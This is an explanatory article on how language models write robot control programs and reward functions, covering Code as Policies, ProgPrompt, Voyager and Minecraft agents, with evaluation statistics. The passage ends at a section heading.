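# Programs written by language models as controllers and reward functions for agents and robots

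## Where a language model's code can sit between an instruction and an action

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write working programs. Since 2022 researchers have used this ability to control robots and play games. They give a general model an instruction in plain English and a list of the functions that the robot or game accepts, and the model writes a program to carry out the instruction. In related work, the model writes only a formula that scores behaviour, and a neural network learns by trial and error to raise its score. Both approaches compete with networks that engineers train directly on recordings of robots at work and that contain no human-readable program.

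### Robot programs before 2022

Engineers wrote robot programs by hand for decades. Lozano-Perez (1983), in *Robot Programming*, sorted their methods into three groups. In "guiding", a worker moves the arm through the positions it should take and the robot replays them. This is easy, but the recording holds no loops, conditions or calculations, so it suits spot welding and painting better than assembly, where the arm has to respond to its sensors. Robot-level languages added conditions and sensor readings, but they required someone expert in both programming and designing motions that depend on sensing. In many of these programs, most of the statements were error checks, such as testing whether a grasp had succeeded. Task-level programming let the user state where objects should end up and left the motions to software. In 1983 it was still a research topic, and it required a complete geometric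 model of the workspace.

Factories often arranged a robot's surroundings so that it needed almost no sensing, with feeders delivering every part to exactly the same spot. Lozano-Perez pointed out that this required a large investment for each new application and left the system nearly unable to handle changes in the product.

Programming robots remained expensive. Pan, Polden and colleagues (2012), in *Recent progress on programming methods for industrial robots*, listed it among the major hurdles to automation in small and medium-sized firms. *Online and Offline Robot Programming via Augmented Reality Workspaces* (2021) still described it as expensive, slow work for people who know both robotics and programming. Researchers at Microsoft, introducing their experiments with ChatGPT, attributed much of the expense to corrections, because a skilled engineer has to stay involved and write new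 code each time the robot does the wrong thing.

"Put the red block in the bowl" is a task-level instruction in Lozano-Perez's sense, because it specifies where an object should end up but not the motions for getting it there. A language model that can turn it into robot-level code does much of the expert's job.

### Policies, controllers and primitives

A policy maps an agent's observations to its actions. For robots, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) writes it as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$, the probability of the next actions $A_t$ given the observation $o_t$, which consists of camera images, the instruction, and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. This definition doesn't require a neural network, so a program written by a language model can also be a policy, called a code policy.

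In the broad sense, a controller is any rule that computes commands from measurements, which makes the term nearly a synonym for policy. On a robot arm, it often means only the fast bottom layer. When a program sends the target "gripper ten centimetres above the bowl", this layer computes the joint angles, plans a path within the arm's limits and follows it using feedback from the motors. Code policies usually run on top of such a layer without changing it.

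Primitives, the ready-made functions that a program may call, sit between the program and the bottom layer. A high-level primitive does a whole subtask, such as picking up one named object and setting it down on another. A low-level primitive does a single step, such as marking which pixels of an image belong to the block, or solving for joint angles. If a primitive is large enough, the model can put the red block in the bowl with one line of code, and the success reflects the work of whoever built the primitive more than the model's ability. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of earlier systems in *CodeActionBench*, since many of those systems relied on object locations, suggested grasps or entire skills supplied from outside. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) addresses the problem by sorting the available functions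 into basic robot and sensor primitives, general-purpose skills, task-specific skills written by a human expert, and task-specific skills written by the agent.

### One instruction, four arrangements

Suppose a robot arm stands at a table with a red block, a few other blocks and a bowl. A language model can be used at four points in the task.

| Arrangement | What does the acting | What a person can read | When the language model runs |
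|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action model | One trained network | The instruction and the resulting motion | Throughout, as part of the network |
| Program written beforehand | The program and its primitives | The program, down to its primitives | Before the robot moves |
| Coding agent during the task | A series of short programs | Each program once it exists, and the log | Throughout, between movements |
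| Written reward function | A network trained on that reward | The reward function | Before and between training runs |

**The network outputs the motions.** A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot data, often a lot of it. Kadam and Parsa report about 10,000 hours for π0, a well-known VLA. For the red block, the network receives the picture and the seven-word instruction and returns a "chunk" of future arm movements. The arm carries these out, the cameras supply a new picture, and the cycle repeats. Chunks help because the network runs only a few times a second, while the arm needs commands tens of times a second.

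A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a kind of end-to-end neural policy, a single trained network that turns sensor input into actions without intermediate steps that a person can read. Smaller networks trained for one job are also end-to-end policies. The definition of a VLA in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) excludes models that only choose among pre-trained skills. The boundary of the end-to-end category is slightly blurry, because some recent VLAs output a short, readable text subtask before they output motions, though the network's weights still produce the motions.

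**A model writes a program, and the program runs.** For the same task a model might write something like this:

```python
block = find("red block")
bowl = find("bowl")
for attempt in range(3):
    grasp(block)
    if holding_something():
        move_above(bowl)
        open_gripper()
        break
    block = find("red block")
```

Here the language model has finished writing the code before the arm moves. A reader can see that the robot will try up to three times, and that after a third failure the program ends without telling anyone. A reader can also find a bug. The program only checks whether the gripper is holding something, so a robot that grabbed the blue block by mistake would carry it to the bowl and stop.

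*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gave this approach its name. Later systems differ in how the program is developed and what happens to it afterwards. Voyager (2023), an agent that plays Minecraft, saved successful programs in a skill library so that it could find and call them again. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), a model spends hours revising a program on a real robot before the team freezes the program. No language model edits a frozen program or chooses its actions as it runs, though the primitives it calls may well contain neural networks.

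**A coding agent keeps writing code while the robot acts.** A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs, inspects and revises code over many steps. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, connected such agents directly to a robot arm. The agent requests a picture, writes code to locate a block, sends the gripper there, checks the result, and writes the next piece of code. If the block slips, the agent can request a closer view or approach from another side, whereas a program fixed in advance can respond only if its author foresaw the slip. Researchers call the setting multi-turn when the model sees the outcome and writes more code during the attempt, and single-turn when it writes one program for the whole attempt.

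Jia and colleagues found that putting an object in a bowl was too easy to be worth measuring, so they chose harder tasks. In one, the agent built a pyramid of blocks from a goal image. It succeeded in all ten trials, which averaged 21.6 minutes and $11.69 of model usage. A variant that sends several movements at once averaged 10.0 minutes and $4.19 over five trials.

**A model writes the score, and a network trains on it.** In reinforcement learning a policy acts, receives a number called the reward at each step, and changes so as to collect more of it. Formally, training looks for the policy with the highest expected total

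$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), runs the current network for a batch of attempts, makes actions that earned more than expected more likely, and limits how far any one update can shift the network's behaviour. The reward function is the formula that produces $r_t$. For the red block, a model might write

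$$r_t = -\lVert g_t - b_t \rVert - \lVert b_t - c \rVert + 10 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{block in bowl}],$$

with $g_t$ the position of the gripper, $b_t$ that of the block and $c$ the centre of the bowl. The first term draws the gripper to the block, the second draws the block to the bowl, and the third pays a bonus whenever the block is inside.

Without the bonus, the formula would still look sensible, but a network could score almost as well by holding the block against the outside of the bowl. Researchers who compare several candidate rewards therefore need a separate measure of success, the fitness function, which here would be whether the block ended up in the bowl. Eureka (2023), the best-known system of this type, has a model write many reward functions and improve the better ones. The language model is no longer involved when the trained network moves the arm. People can still read the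 formula that shaped the training, but the network itself is as opaque as a VLA. *Weights or Skills?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction.

### Robust, competitive, auditable

A policy is robust if it keeps succeeding when the objects, instructions or scenes change. In the red block example, one might swap the bowl for a glass one, change the instruction to "drop the crimson cube in the dish", or put a second bowl on the table. The first change tests the object detector behind `find`, the second tests the model's grasp of language, and the third tests the program's unstated assumption that there is only one bowl. A test that never varies can hide such weaknesses. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Code has a characteristic weakness, which Jena and colleagues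 describe as brittleness when perception mislabels what is on the table, because the program then performs the requested action on the wrong object.

To be competitive, a program has to roughly match a neural policy's success, speed and cost on the same task. In *Next-Manip*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) summarise the usual trade-off for agents that stay in the loop. Learned policies carry out familiar tasks quickly, precisely and cheaply. Agents are better at reasoning and recovering from failures, but repeated model calls make them slow and expensive. A trained network or a frozen program costs a lot to develop but little to run. An agent needs no training for the task, but each attempt costs money, so at $11.69 each, a thousand pyramids would cost about $11,690. The actual total would probably be lower, because Jia and colleagues found that saved programs and notes shorten later trials.

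Code is auditable if a person or a tool can use it to predict or check behaviour. Readable code does not always meet this standard. `find("red block")` is easy to read, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the detector will mistake a red cup for the block. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that perception, physical state and human intent are not themselves code, even when code handles them. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) adds that code is discrete and symbolic while physical execution is continuous and partly random, so a robot running a correct program can still drop the block. Coding agents are harder to audit because they write new programs as they work. An inspector can check each program just before it runs or read the log afterwards, but cannot approve the whole behaviour in advance.

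### How to read a success rate

Robot trials are slow, so most of the success rates in this field rest on few of them. Each trial counts as 1 or 0. If the true chance of success is $p$, one trial has variance $p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ independent trials has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

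A measured rate of 90% over 30 trials has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 30} \approx 0.055$, or 5.5 percentage points. The customary margin is two standard errors either way, so the result is consistent with a true rate from about 79% to nearly 100%.

Comparisons between success rates are even less certain, because both rates have sampling error. In a test in *ACE-CaP-0* where a robot plugs in a charger, a program developed with robot demonstrations available on request succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, and one developed with videos of human hands succeeded in 22 of 30. The gap is 13 percentage points with a standard error of about 10, so two equally good programs would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in five.

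The formula breaks down at extreme success rates. For 30 successes in 30 trials, it gives an error of zero, even though a program with a true success rate of 90% would succeed in all 30 about 4% of the time. The accelerated pyramid builder's five successes in five trials are weaker evidence than they look, since a policy that works only 55% of the time would produce the same result about 5% of the time.

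The standard error also reflects only chance variation between trials of one program. A model asked to develop the program again may write a better or worse one. The charger experiments had only one development run per condition, probably because each run took between 2.6 and 7.2 hours.

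## How Code as Policies turns an instruction into a robot program

Code as Policies, which Liang and colleagues developed at Google in 2022, is the clearest example of a program written before the robot moves. The team used Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained to write code, with no extra training on robots. Given the first part of a file, Codex produced a likely continuation. Code as Policies puts together the first part of a file whose likely continuation is a robot program, then runs the continuation that Codex produces.

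### From comment to code

The prompt, the part of the file that the researchers write in advance, contains hints and worked examples. Hints list the functions the model may call, mostly as import lines such as `from utils import get_pos, put_first_on_second`. Each worked example is an instruction written as a Python comment, followed by the code that carries it out. The user's instruction goes at the end as one more comment, and Codex writes the code under it.

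For "move the coke can a bit to the right", Liang and colleagues give this program (the remarks after the # signs are additions):

```python
while not obj_in_gripper("coke can"):   # until the can is between the fingers
    robot.move_gripper_to("coke can")
robot.close_gripper()                   # take hold of it
pos = robot.gripper.position            # where is the hand now?
robot.move_gripper(pos.x, pos.y+0.1, pos.z)   # go 10 cm to the right
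robot.open_gripper()                    # let go
```

The instruction doesn't specify how far "a bit" is, so the model had to pick a number. Earlier language-model planners, including Google's own SayCan, answered such requests with steps in English, such as "Move a bit right". That step works only if somebody has already built a skill for moving things a bit to the right. The program needs only a general function that moves the gripper to given coordinates, and the same function would work for "a lot to the left".

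The program's faults are also easy to spot. The height `pos.z` stays the same throughout, so the arm drags the can across the table instead of lifting it. The loop has no limit on attempts, and nothing after `close_gripper()` checks that the fingers are holding anything.

Small details of the prompt affect the code the model writes. Liang and colleagues found that a bug in an example led to unreliable programs, and that descriptive names helped. For instance, adding `_np` to a variable's name indicated that it held an array from NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical work. A copy of the tabletop prompt that the user LeroyWaa posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face has 31 worked examples. In one, the instruction is to cut the bowls in half, and the code makes the robot reply that it can only move objects around. Another contains a bug, contrary to the researchers' own rule. The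 instruction is to make a stack with a yellow bowl in the middle, but the code stacks a yellow block.

The system appends each finished instruction and its code to the prompt so that the model can handle requests that depend on earlier ones, such as "undo that". According to the notes to the team's *Code as Policies Tabletop Manipulation Interactive Demo*, the model may start to ignore the early examples after ten or more instructions in a row.

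A full system uses several prompts. In the tabletop system, one handles the user's instruction, and others turn phrases into object names, turn phrases into positions, answer questions and write new functions. When the main program calls `parse_obj('the left most block')`, the system sends that phrase to Codex with a separate prompt. Codex writes a few lines that compare the blocks' coordinates, and Python runs them and returns a name. If the call is inside a loop, this repeats on every pass while the robot is working. The plan is fixed before the arm starts to move, but the language model may still be being used to identify which block the plan applies to, so the program is not strictly frozen.

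### Writing the functions that are missing

Codex sometimes writes programs that call functions that do not exist, which would normally cause a crash. Liang and colleagues used these calls to write longer programs, a method they call hierarchical code generation.

The system uses Python to parse the program into a syntax tree, a structured list of its parts. From the tree, it collects the name of every function the program calls and checks which ones are undefined. It has Codex write each missing function, using a prompt made for that purpose. It then checks the new function in the same way, and continues until every call has a definition.

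Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a request about "blocks with area bigger than 0.2 that are left of the red bowl". To find those blocks, Codex called a function that the hints listed but nobody had implemented. When prompted to write that function, Codex produced a short filter that keeps the objects whose area is above a given threshold. The filter gets each area by calling `get_obj_bbox_area`, which did not exist either, so Codex wrote it too. This second function gets the corners of the object's bounding box from the existing function `get_obj_bbox_xyxy` and returns the width times the height, $(x_2 - x_1)(y_2 - y_1)$. The prompt did not explain what `get_obj_bbox_xyxy` returns, so Codex inferred the order of the four numbers from the name.

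Code as Policies measures the benefit of hierarchical generation on RoboCodeGen, a set of 37 robotics-themed programming problems such as finding the closest point in a set or checking whether one box contains another. A solution counts if it passes human-written tests, and no robot is involved. The larger Codex model solved 81% of the problems when it wrote each answer as one flat piece of code and 95% with hierarchical generation, a difference of five problems. The smaller Codex model gained only one problem (54% to 57%), so the technique seems to need a model that already codes fairly well. It helped most on problems that required longer code than the examples contained.

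On HumanEval, a general test of 164 programming problems, the main reported improvement was from 45.7% to 53.0%. Part of that came from giving Codex a prompt with examples, which raised the flat version to 50.6%. Codex left a function to define later in only 6.5% of the problems.

A separate experiment helps explain why code is useful for controlling a robot. Liang and colleagues asked Codex 51 questions about objects on a table, such as which block is closest to the blue bowl, or where to put three points on a line between two bowls. Codex got 35% right when it answered directly in English and 58% when it first reasoned step by step in English. It got 98% when it wrote code and Python did the arithmetic. Codex could interpret "closest" but was bad at computing distances without running code.

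### Running the program

Before running the code, the system checks that it contains no import statements, no names beginning with a double underscore, and no calls to `exec` or `eval`, two Python functions that run text as code. The program then runs with access to a fixed list of functions and an empty space for its own variables.

These rules make it harder for a program to reach the rest of the computer. They don't restrict motion, so a program that swings the arm into a lamp would pass. Liang and Zeng (2022) acknowledged in *Robots That Write Their Own Code* that a program may make the hardware do something unintended unless a person checks it before it runs. They suggested building limits into the primitives, but added that new combinations of safe primitives might still be unsafe.

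The system also does not test the program before running it. The researchers tried having a language model correct faulty code, but they left this step out because the corrections were inconsistent and sometimes changed what a function did.

### The test against CLIPort

The paper's main robot experiment simulated an arm with a two-fingered gripper and a set of coloured blocks and bowls. The arm received instructions built from 14 templates, such as "Put all the blocks on the <corner/side>". Liang and colleagues ran 50 trials per template, drawing new colours, places and starting positions for each. They divided the templates into "long-horizon" tasks, which mostly take several moves, and "spatial-geometric" tasks, which depend on working out where things are.

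The main baseline was CLIPort, a neural network from Shridhar, Manuelli and Fox's *CLIPort* (2021). It takes camera and depth images plus an instruction, and outputs one position for picking up an object and another for putting it down. Liang and colleagues trained it on 30,000 demonstrations, while their own system had one worked example for each seen task. They also tested a language model that planned in English, but it could attempt only the long-horizon tasks.

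In the table, "details" are the words that fill the blanks in a template, such as colours, corners and directions. "Seen" means the item was allowed in CLIPort's training data or in the language model's prompt. All figures are percentages.

| Details | Instructions | Task family | CLIPort, stopped on success | CLIPort alone | English planner | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | Long-horizon | 78.8 | 18.4 | 86.4 | 97.2 |
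| Seen | Seen | Spatial | 97.3 | 57.3 | n/a | 89.3 |
| Unseen | Seen | Long-horizon | 36.8 | 8.8 | 88.0 | 97.6 |
| Unseen | Seen | Spatial | 0.0 | 0.0 | n/a | 73.3 |
| Unseen | Unseen | Long-horizon | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.0 | 80.0 |
| Unseen | Unseen | Spatial | 1.3 | 0.0 | n/a | 62.0 |

On spatial tasks that CLIPort had been trained on, it succeeded 97.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% for Code as Policies. The whole gap comes from one of the three task templates, in which the robot picks up the block on a given side of a bowl and moves it to a corner or edge. Code as Policies succeeded 72% of the time on that template and 98% on the other two. With new details and new instructions, its success rate fell to 62% on spatial tasks and 80% on long-horizon ones, while CLIPort succeeded in 2 of 300 trials.

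The main comparison gave CLIPort a large advantage. The network cannot detect when a task is finished, so the simulator stopped it at the moment of success. When it instead carried out ten actions and the researchers checked the result afterwards, its success rate fell from 97.3% to 57.3%.

The program also had an advantage, and probably a bigger one. CLIPort had to find the blocks in images, while the program got their positions by calling `get_obj_pos`. According to the notes to the interactive demo, which uses the same simulated table, this function read the true positions directly from the simulator. The experiment therefore tested both vision and language understanding in CLIPort, but only language understanding in the program. It is good evidence that a language model can turn new wording into correct steps and coordinates, but weak evidence that code policies handle objects better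 than neural ones.

CLIPort's results on individual templates support the same conclusion. With blocks in colours it had never trained on, it succeeded in 96% of trials at "Stack all the blocks", an instruction that doesn't mention a colour. It failed every trial that asked it to put all the blocks on an unfamiliar side or corner. The network could apparently move the new blocks, but it couldn't link an unfamiliar word to a thing or place on the table. Codex had been trained on a vast amount of text that included words like "purple" and "bottom right".

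The code also did poorly on some unseen instructions. It succeeded in 38% of trials when told to move a block "a lot" in some direction from a bowl. When told to put blocks in bowls of a different colour, it succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 92% for the English planner.

The 50 trials per template may also provide less information than 50 independent trials. The team set Codex to always pick its most likely output, so similar instructions will tend to produce similar programs with the same misunderstandings. The usual standard error doesn't account for this correlation.

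All of these scores are dated. CLIPort was trained on a single graphics card and is far smaller than today's vision-language-action models. Codex is no longer available. OpenAI announced its withdrawal with three days' notice, and AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* warned that papers built on it would no longer be reproducible.

### What happened on real robots

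Liang and colleagues ran the method on three real robot set-ups, which they describe as showing the range of commands "without quantitative evaluations", so none of the paper's percentages comes from a physical robot.

In the first, an arm with a marker drew a 5 cm hexagon on a whiteboard, bisected it with a line, made both bigger and erased them. Later it had to draw a square around "the sweeter fruit". In the second, an arm with a suction gripper rearranged toys on a table. In one sequence of commands, it was told to arrange blocks in a square, enlarge the square, undo that change and rotate the square by 45 degrees. In the third, a wheeled robot with an arm had to circle a barstool in an office kitchen until it saw a banana. It also had to put a Coke can and an apple in the right waste bins after a person told it which bin was which.

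The same general method controlled three different machines after the researchers changed the prompts and function lists. The paper presents examples of successful runs but doesn't report how many attempts were made, so how often the method worked is unknown.

### Who did the hard part

The tabletop programs pick up and place objects by calling `put_first_on_second`, a hand-written routine. It moves the suction gripper above the object, lowers it until it touches something, turns on the suction, and then roughly reverses these steps at the target. The program gives the routine two names, or a name and a 2D position on the table. In the simulated demo, the routine could not pick up bowls and did not check for collisions.

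Separate neural networks detected the objects, ViLD in the kitchen and MDETR on the table and whiteboard. Each takes a description such as "blue block" and marks the matching pixels, and a depth camera converts those into a position in space. The researchers gave the system a list of object names in advance. They also used only one object of each kind, because the system could not track which duplicate was which from one image to the next. Even so, they attributed many real-world failures to the detectors. MDETR found blocks more reliably when the researchers called them "square".

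In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) raise the familiar objection to large primitives, citing `stack_objs_in_order()` as an example of a function tuned by people. But the 2022 paper shows Codex writing this function as a short loop around `put_first_on_second`. The objection applies much better to `put_first_on_second`. Both their benchmark and that of Lyu and colleagues test what models can do without such ready-made functions.

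Liang and colleagues did try Codex at a lower level, on toy problems. In one, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Codex wrote a standard proportional-derivative controller, which computes

$$u = k_p\,\theta + k_d\,\dot\theta$$

from the pole's angle $\theta$ and the speed $\dot\theta$ at which the angle is changing. It pushes the cart left if $u$ is negative and right otherwise. Codex set both constants to 1, and this kept the pole up as long as it started nearly upright. Codex also wrote a controller that steered a simulated arm by the torques at its joints, though it ignored gravity. In both cases the prompt had to mention this type of controller, and the method had no way to adjust the constants after watching the result. Harder control problems usually need that adjustment.

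The limits that Code as Policies lists follow from the same structure. A program can use only what the detectors can describe, and no model at the time could detect whether a movement was "bumpy". It can do only what the primitives allow, and each primitive can have only a few adjustable settings before the prompt becomes overloaded. Commands that are much longer or more abstract than the worked examples tend to fail. "Build a house with the blocks" would be difficult because no example shows how to build anything complicated in three dimensions. The method also assumes that every instruction is possible, and there is no way to know beforehand whether a program is correct.

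### ProgPrompt

*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) presented a similar design in the same month. Its prompt also looks like the start of a Python file, with an import line for the robot's actions, a list of the objects present and a few complete example programs. The model then writes a function such as `microwave_salmon()`. These programs are simpler because they string together whole actions on named objects and do no geometry, but they check conditions more carefully. For example, before grabbing the salmon, the program asserts that the robot is close to it and runs `find('salmon')` first if it isn't.

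The team tested this in VirtualHome, a simulated household, on ten tasks with five runs each. 34% of runs reached the goal with GPT-3, a general language model, and 40% did with Codex. Removing the assertions and explanatory comments from the examples cut GPT-3's score to 18%. GPT-3 never completed a task when prompted in ordinary English. The scoring accepted only one final state per task, so a robot that microwaved the salmon and then set it down in an unexpected place would fail.

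Singh and colleagues also ran nine trials on a real arm, intended as a qualitative demonstration. The arm had a single ready-made action for picking up one object and putting it in or on another. Seven trials succeeded, one failed because of a gripper fault, and one failed because the model misidentified a soup can as a bottle. They had to leave out the assertions because their set-up could not reliably track what was happening on the table.

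## How Voyager builds a library of reusable skills in Minecraft

Code as Policies could write a missing function, but kept it only for the session. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent that saves its working programs and calls them from later ones. The agent plays Minecraft, a game in which players explore a world made of blocks, gather materials and craft tools. The game suits a skill library because its tools depend on one another. A player needs a wooden pickaxe to dig stone, a stone pickaxe to dig iron ore and an iron pickaxe to dig diamonds, so a program for an early step stays useful later.

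Voyager uses OpenAI's GPT-4 without any extra training. GPT-4 writes JavaScript programs that control the player through Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots.

### Choosing a task, writing the program, storing it

Each cycle starts with GPT-4 choosing a task. It receives a text description of the player's belongings, surroundings and health, along with lists of finished and failed tasks, and proposes one task, such as mining three logs or killing a zombie. The prompt calls for tasks that are new but within reach, and it excludes building and placing things because Voyager has no vision and could not confirm the result.

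A second GPT-4 prompt produces the program. The prompt lists functions that the team wrote on top of Mineflayer, and several of these are high-level primitives. `killMob`, for instance, walks up to an animal or monster, fights it and collects what it drops. Voyager runs the program and gives GPT-4 three kinds of feedback:

- Messages from the game functions, for example that crafting a stick requires two more planks.
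- Errors from the JavaScript interpreter. GPT-4 once tried to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and the error led it to craft a wooden axe instead.
- A verdict from another GPT-4 prompt, which compares the task with the player's final inventory and condition and suggests a remedy if the task failed.

GPT-4 then revises the program. If it still fails after four rounds, Voyager moves on to another task and may come back to this one later.

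When the verdict is positive, the program enters the library. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a short description of it, and a third model turns the description into an embedding, a long list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. To find old programs for a new task, GPT-3.5 first drafts a general suggestion for how to do the task. Voyager embeds that suggestion together with the latest game feedback and looks for the nearest descriptions. The usual measure of nearness between a query $q$ and a description $d$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

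$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}.$$

Voyager adds the five nearest programs from its library to GPT-4's prompt. In a test with 309 samples, the top result was the correct program 80.2% of the time, and the top five included it 96.5% of the time.

### One skill, from proposal to reuse

Examples in Voyager's prompts illustrate this process. Suppose the task is to craft a wooden pickaxe. After GPT-4's first program, the player has a crafting table, six planks and four sticks, but no pickaxe. The checking prompt returns a failure, with advice to use three planks and two sticks at the table. GPT-4 revises the program, the pickaxe appears in the inventory, and Voyager stores the function as `craftWoodenPickaxe`.

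Later the task is to mine cobblestone, which requires a pickaxe. The search returns `craftWoodenPickaxe`, and GPT-4 writes a new function that calls it. In simplified form:

```javascript
async function mineCobblestone(bot) {
  if (!has("wooden_pickaxe"))
    await craftWoodenPickaxe(bot);    // the stored skill
  hold("wooden_pickaxe");
  await exploreUntil(stoneInSight);   // team's primitive
  await mineBlock(bot, "stone", 8);   // team's primitive
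}
```

If this works, Voyager adds `mineCobblestone` to the library with its own description. Programs for making a furnace or a stone pickaxe can then call it, so GPT-4 doesn't have to write the code for crafting a wooden pickaxe again.

### What the experiments measured

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three general methods for running language models as agents: ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT. All three were designed for text tasks, so the team adapted them to Minecraft. Each method had three runs of up to 160 rounds of code writing. Voyager found an average of 63 different items per run, 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT, the next best method. Three runs are few, but the gap is too large to be chance, since Voyager found 58 to 67 items per run and AutoGPT found 11 to 25.

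The table shows the average number of rounds each method needed to reach each goal. The first four goals are the levels of tools in the original world. For the last four, the team emptied the player's inventory, moved the player to a new world and allowed 50 rounds. Where any of the three attempts failed, the table gives the number that succeeded.

| Goal | AutoGPT | AutoGPT with Voyager's library | Voyager without library | Voyager |
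|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 92 | not tested | 7 | 6 |
| Stone tool | 94 | not tested | 9 | 11 |
| Iron tool | 135 | not tested | 29 | 21 |
| Diamond tool | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 102 (1 of 3) |
| New world: diamond pickaxe | 0 of 3 | 39 (1 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) | 19 |
| New world: golden sword | 0 of 3 | 30 (1 of 3) | 30 | 18 |
| New world: lava bucket | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 27 | 21 |
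| New world: compass | 0 of 3 | 30 (2 of 3) | 26 | 18 |

In the paper's best-known result, Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than earlier methods. The skill library contributed little to this speedup, since Voyager without it was still about 13 times faster than those methods. The two versions also took similar numbers of rounds to reach stone and iron tools. Only the full version made a diamond tool, but in just one of three runs, which is weak evidence of a difference.

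The library's effect is clearer in the new world. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 of 12 without it, but the library reduced the number of rounds Voyager needed on all four tasks, by 22% to 47%. The library also seemed to help AutoGPT, which succeeded in four of 12 attempts with it and none of 12 without it. If the library made no difference, all four successes would occur in the attempts with the library about 5% of the time. The new world had a different map but the same rules and recipes, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer.

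Removing other parts of Voyager reduced the number of items it found by more than removing the library did. The number fell by 93% when a random list of targets replaced GPT-4's choice of task, because many targets came up before the player had the tools for them. It fell by 73% when Voyager no longer checked whether a task had succeeded. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did. Without the library, Voyager kept pace with the full version at first and then levelled off. Most of its lead over the other methods therefore came from a capable model that attempted tasks in a sensible order and could tell when it had finished one.

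The set-up also made the game easier, because a player that died came back nearby with all its belongings and the team had added helpful messages to the Mineflayer functions. In these results, "faster" means fewer rounds of code writing, not necessarily less playing time or lower cost.

### Why this is not a win over neural players

Voyager receives the names of nearby blocks as text, and its programs can look up where those blocks are and craft a pickaxe with one function call. The main neural agents that play Minecraft see only the screen, and to craft the same pickaxe they have to open the crafting table and drag each ingredient to the right square with the mouse. Wang and colleagues therefore did not test Voyager against such agents, writing that it "would not be an apple-to-apple comparison". They only list differences in the systems' designs, including what each one observes and how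 it acts.

Training a neural network to play Minecraft is hard. Twenty times a second, the agent in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) chooses among more than 4,000 key combinations while also moving the mouse. VPT, an agent that OpenAI released in 2022, learned from about 2,000 hours of play with recorded key presses and then practised for about 230,000 hours in the game. Dreamer 3 was the first agent to collect diamonds from scratch without human data, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). It needed only 1,400 hours of practice, but its developers simplified some of the controls and designed a reward by hand.

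Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft from recordings, without playing the game itself. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used 2,541 hours of recorded play to train a network that predicts what the screen will show after each action, and the agent practised inside those predictions. In 1,000 one-hour test games, played in new worlds and starting with no items, it made a stone pickaxe in over 90% and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found diamonds in 0.7%. A vision-language-action model trained on the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%.

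Ryu and colleagues' system, Mirror, improves on this. One network generates a short video of what an expert would do next, and a second works out which keys and mouse movements would produce it. The second network can learn even from attempts that don't match the planned video, because each one still pairs an action with what the screen showed afterwards, which is a correct training example. Mirror is the first system to obtain an iron pickaxe this way with neither a reward nor recorded expert actions. A separate version trained on recorded actions found diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4, which would put Mirror at roughly 5% of games. *GameWAM* (2026) reports the highest average success rate on MCU, a benchmark of more than 800 shorter Minecraft tasks, also with a neural agent that uses the game's normal controls.

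These percentages can't be compared with Voyager's one diamond tool in three runs. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer test of how much the interface matters, because it keeps the model the same and changes only what it sees and controls. The test covers eight stages of the game, scored from 0 to 100. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.4 using screenshots, keyboard and mouse, with the game paused while it decided what to do. With text descriptions and ready-made actions such as "mine this block", it scored 81.0 and completed five stages instead of none. When the game kept running, it scored 30.3 with screenshots and 51.2 with text. The text version also came with a map and notes, and each combination of task and interface had only one run, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But other models improved by similar or larger amounts, so it seems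 safe to conclude that a Mineflayer-style interface removes a large part of the difficulty.

Programs using that interface have since progressed much further in the game than Voyager did. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four coding agents from Google DeepMind the standard Mineflayer library and the goal of killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which they wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. This was a single run on the Easy setting, and it cost about $520 at introductory list prices. Mineflayer also gave the agents information that human players can't see, such as the location of ore behind solid rock.

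### Do stored skills help?

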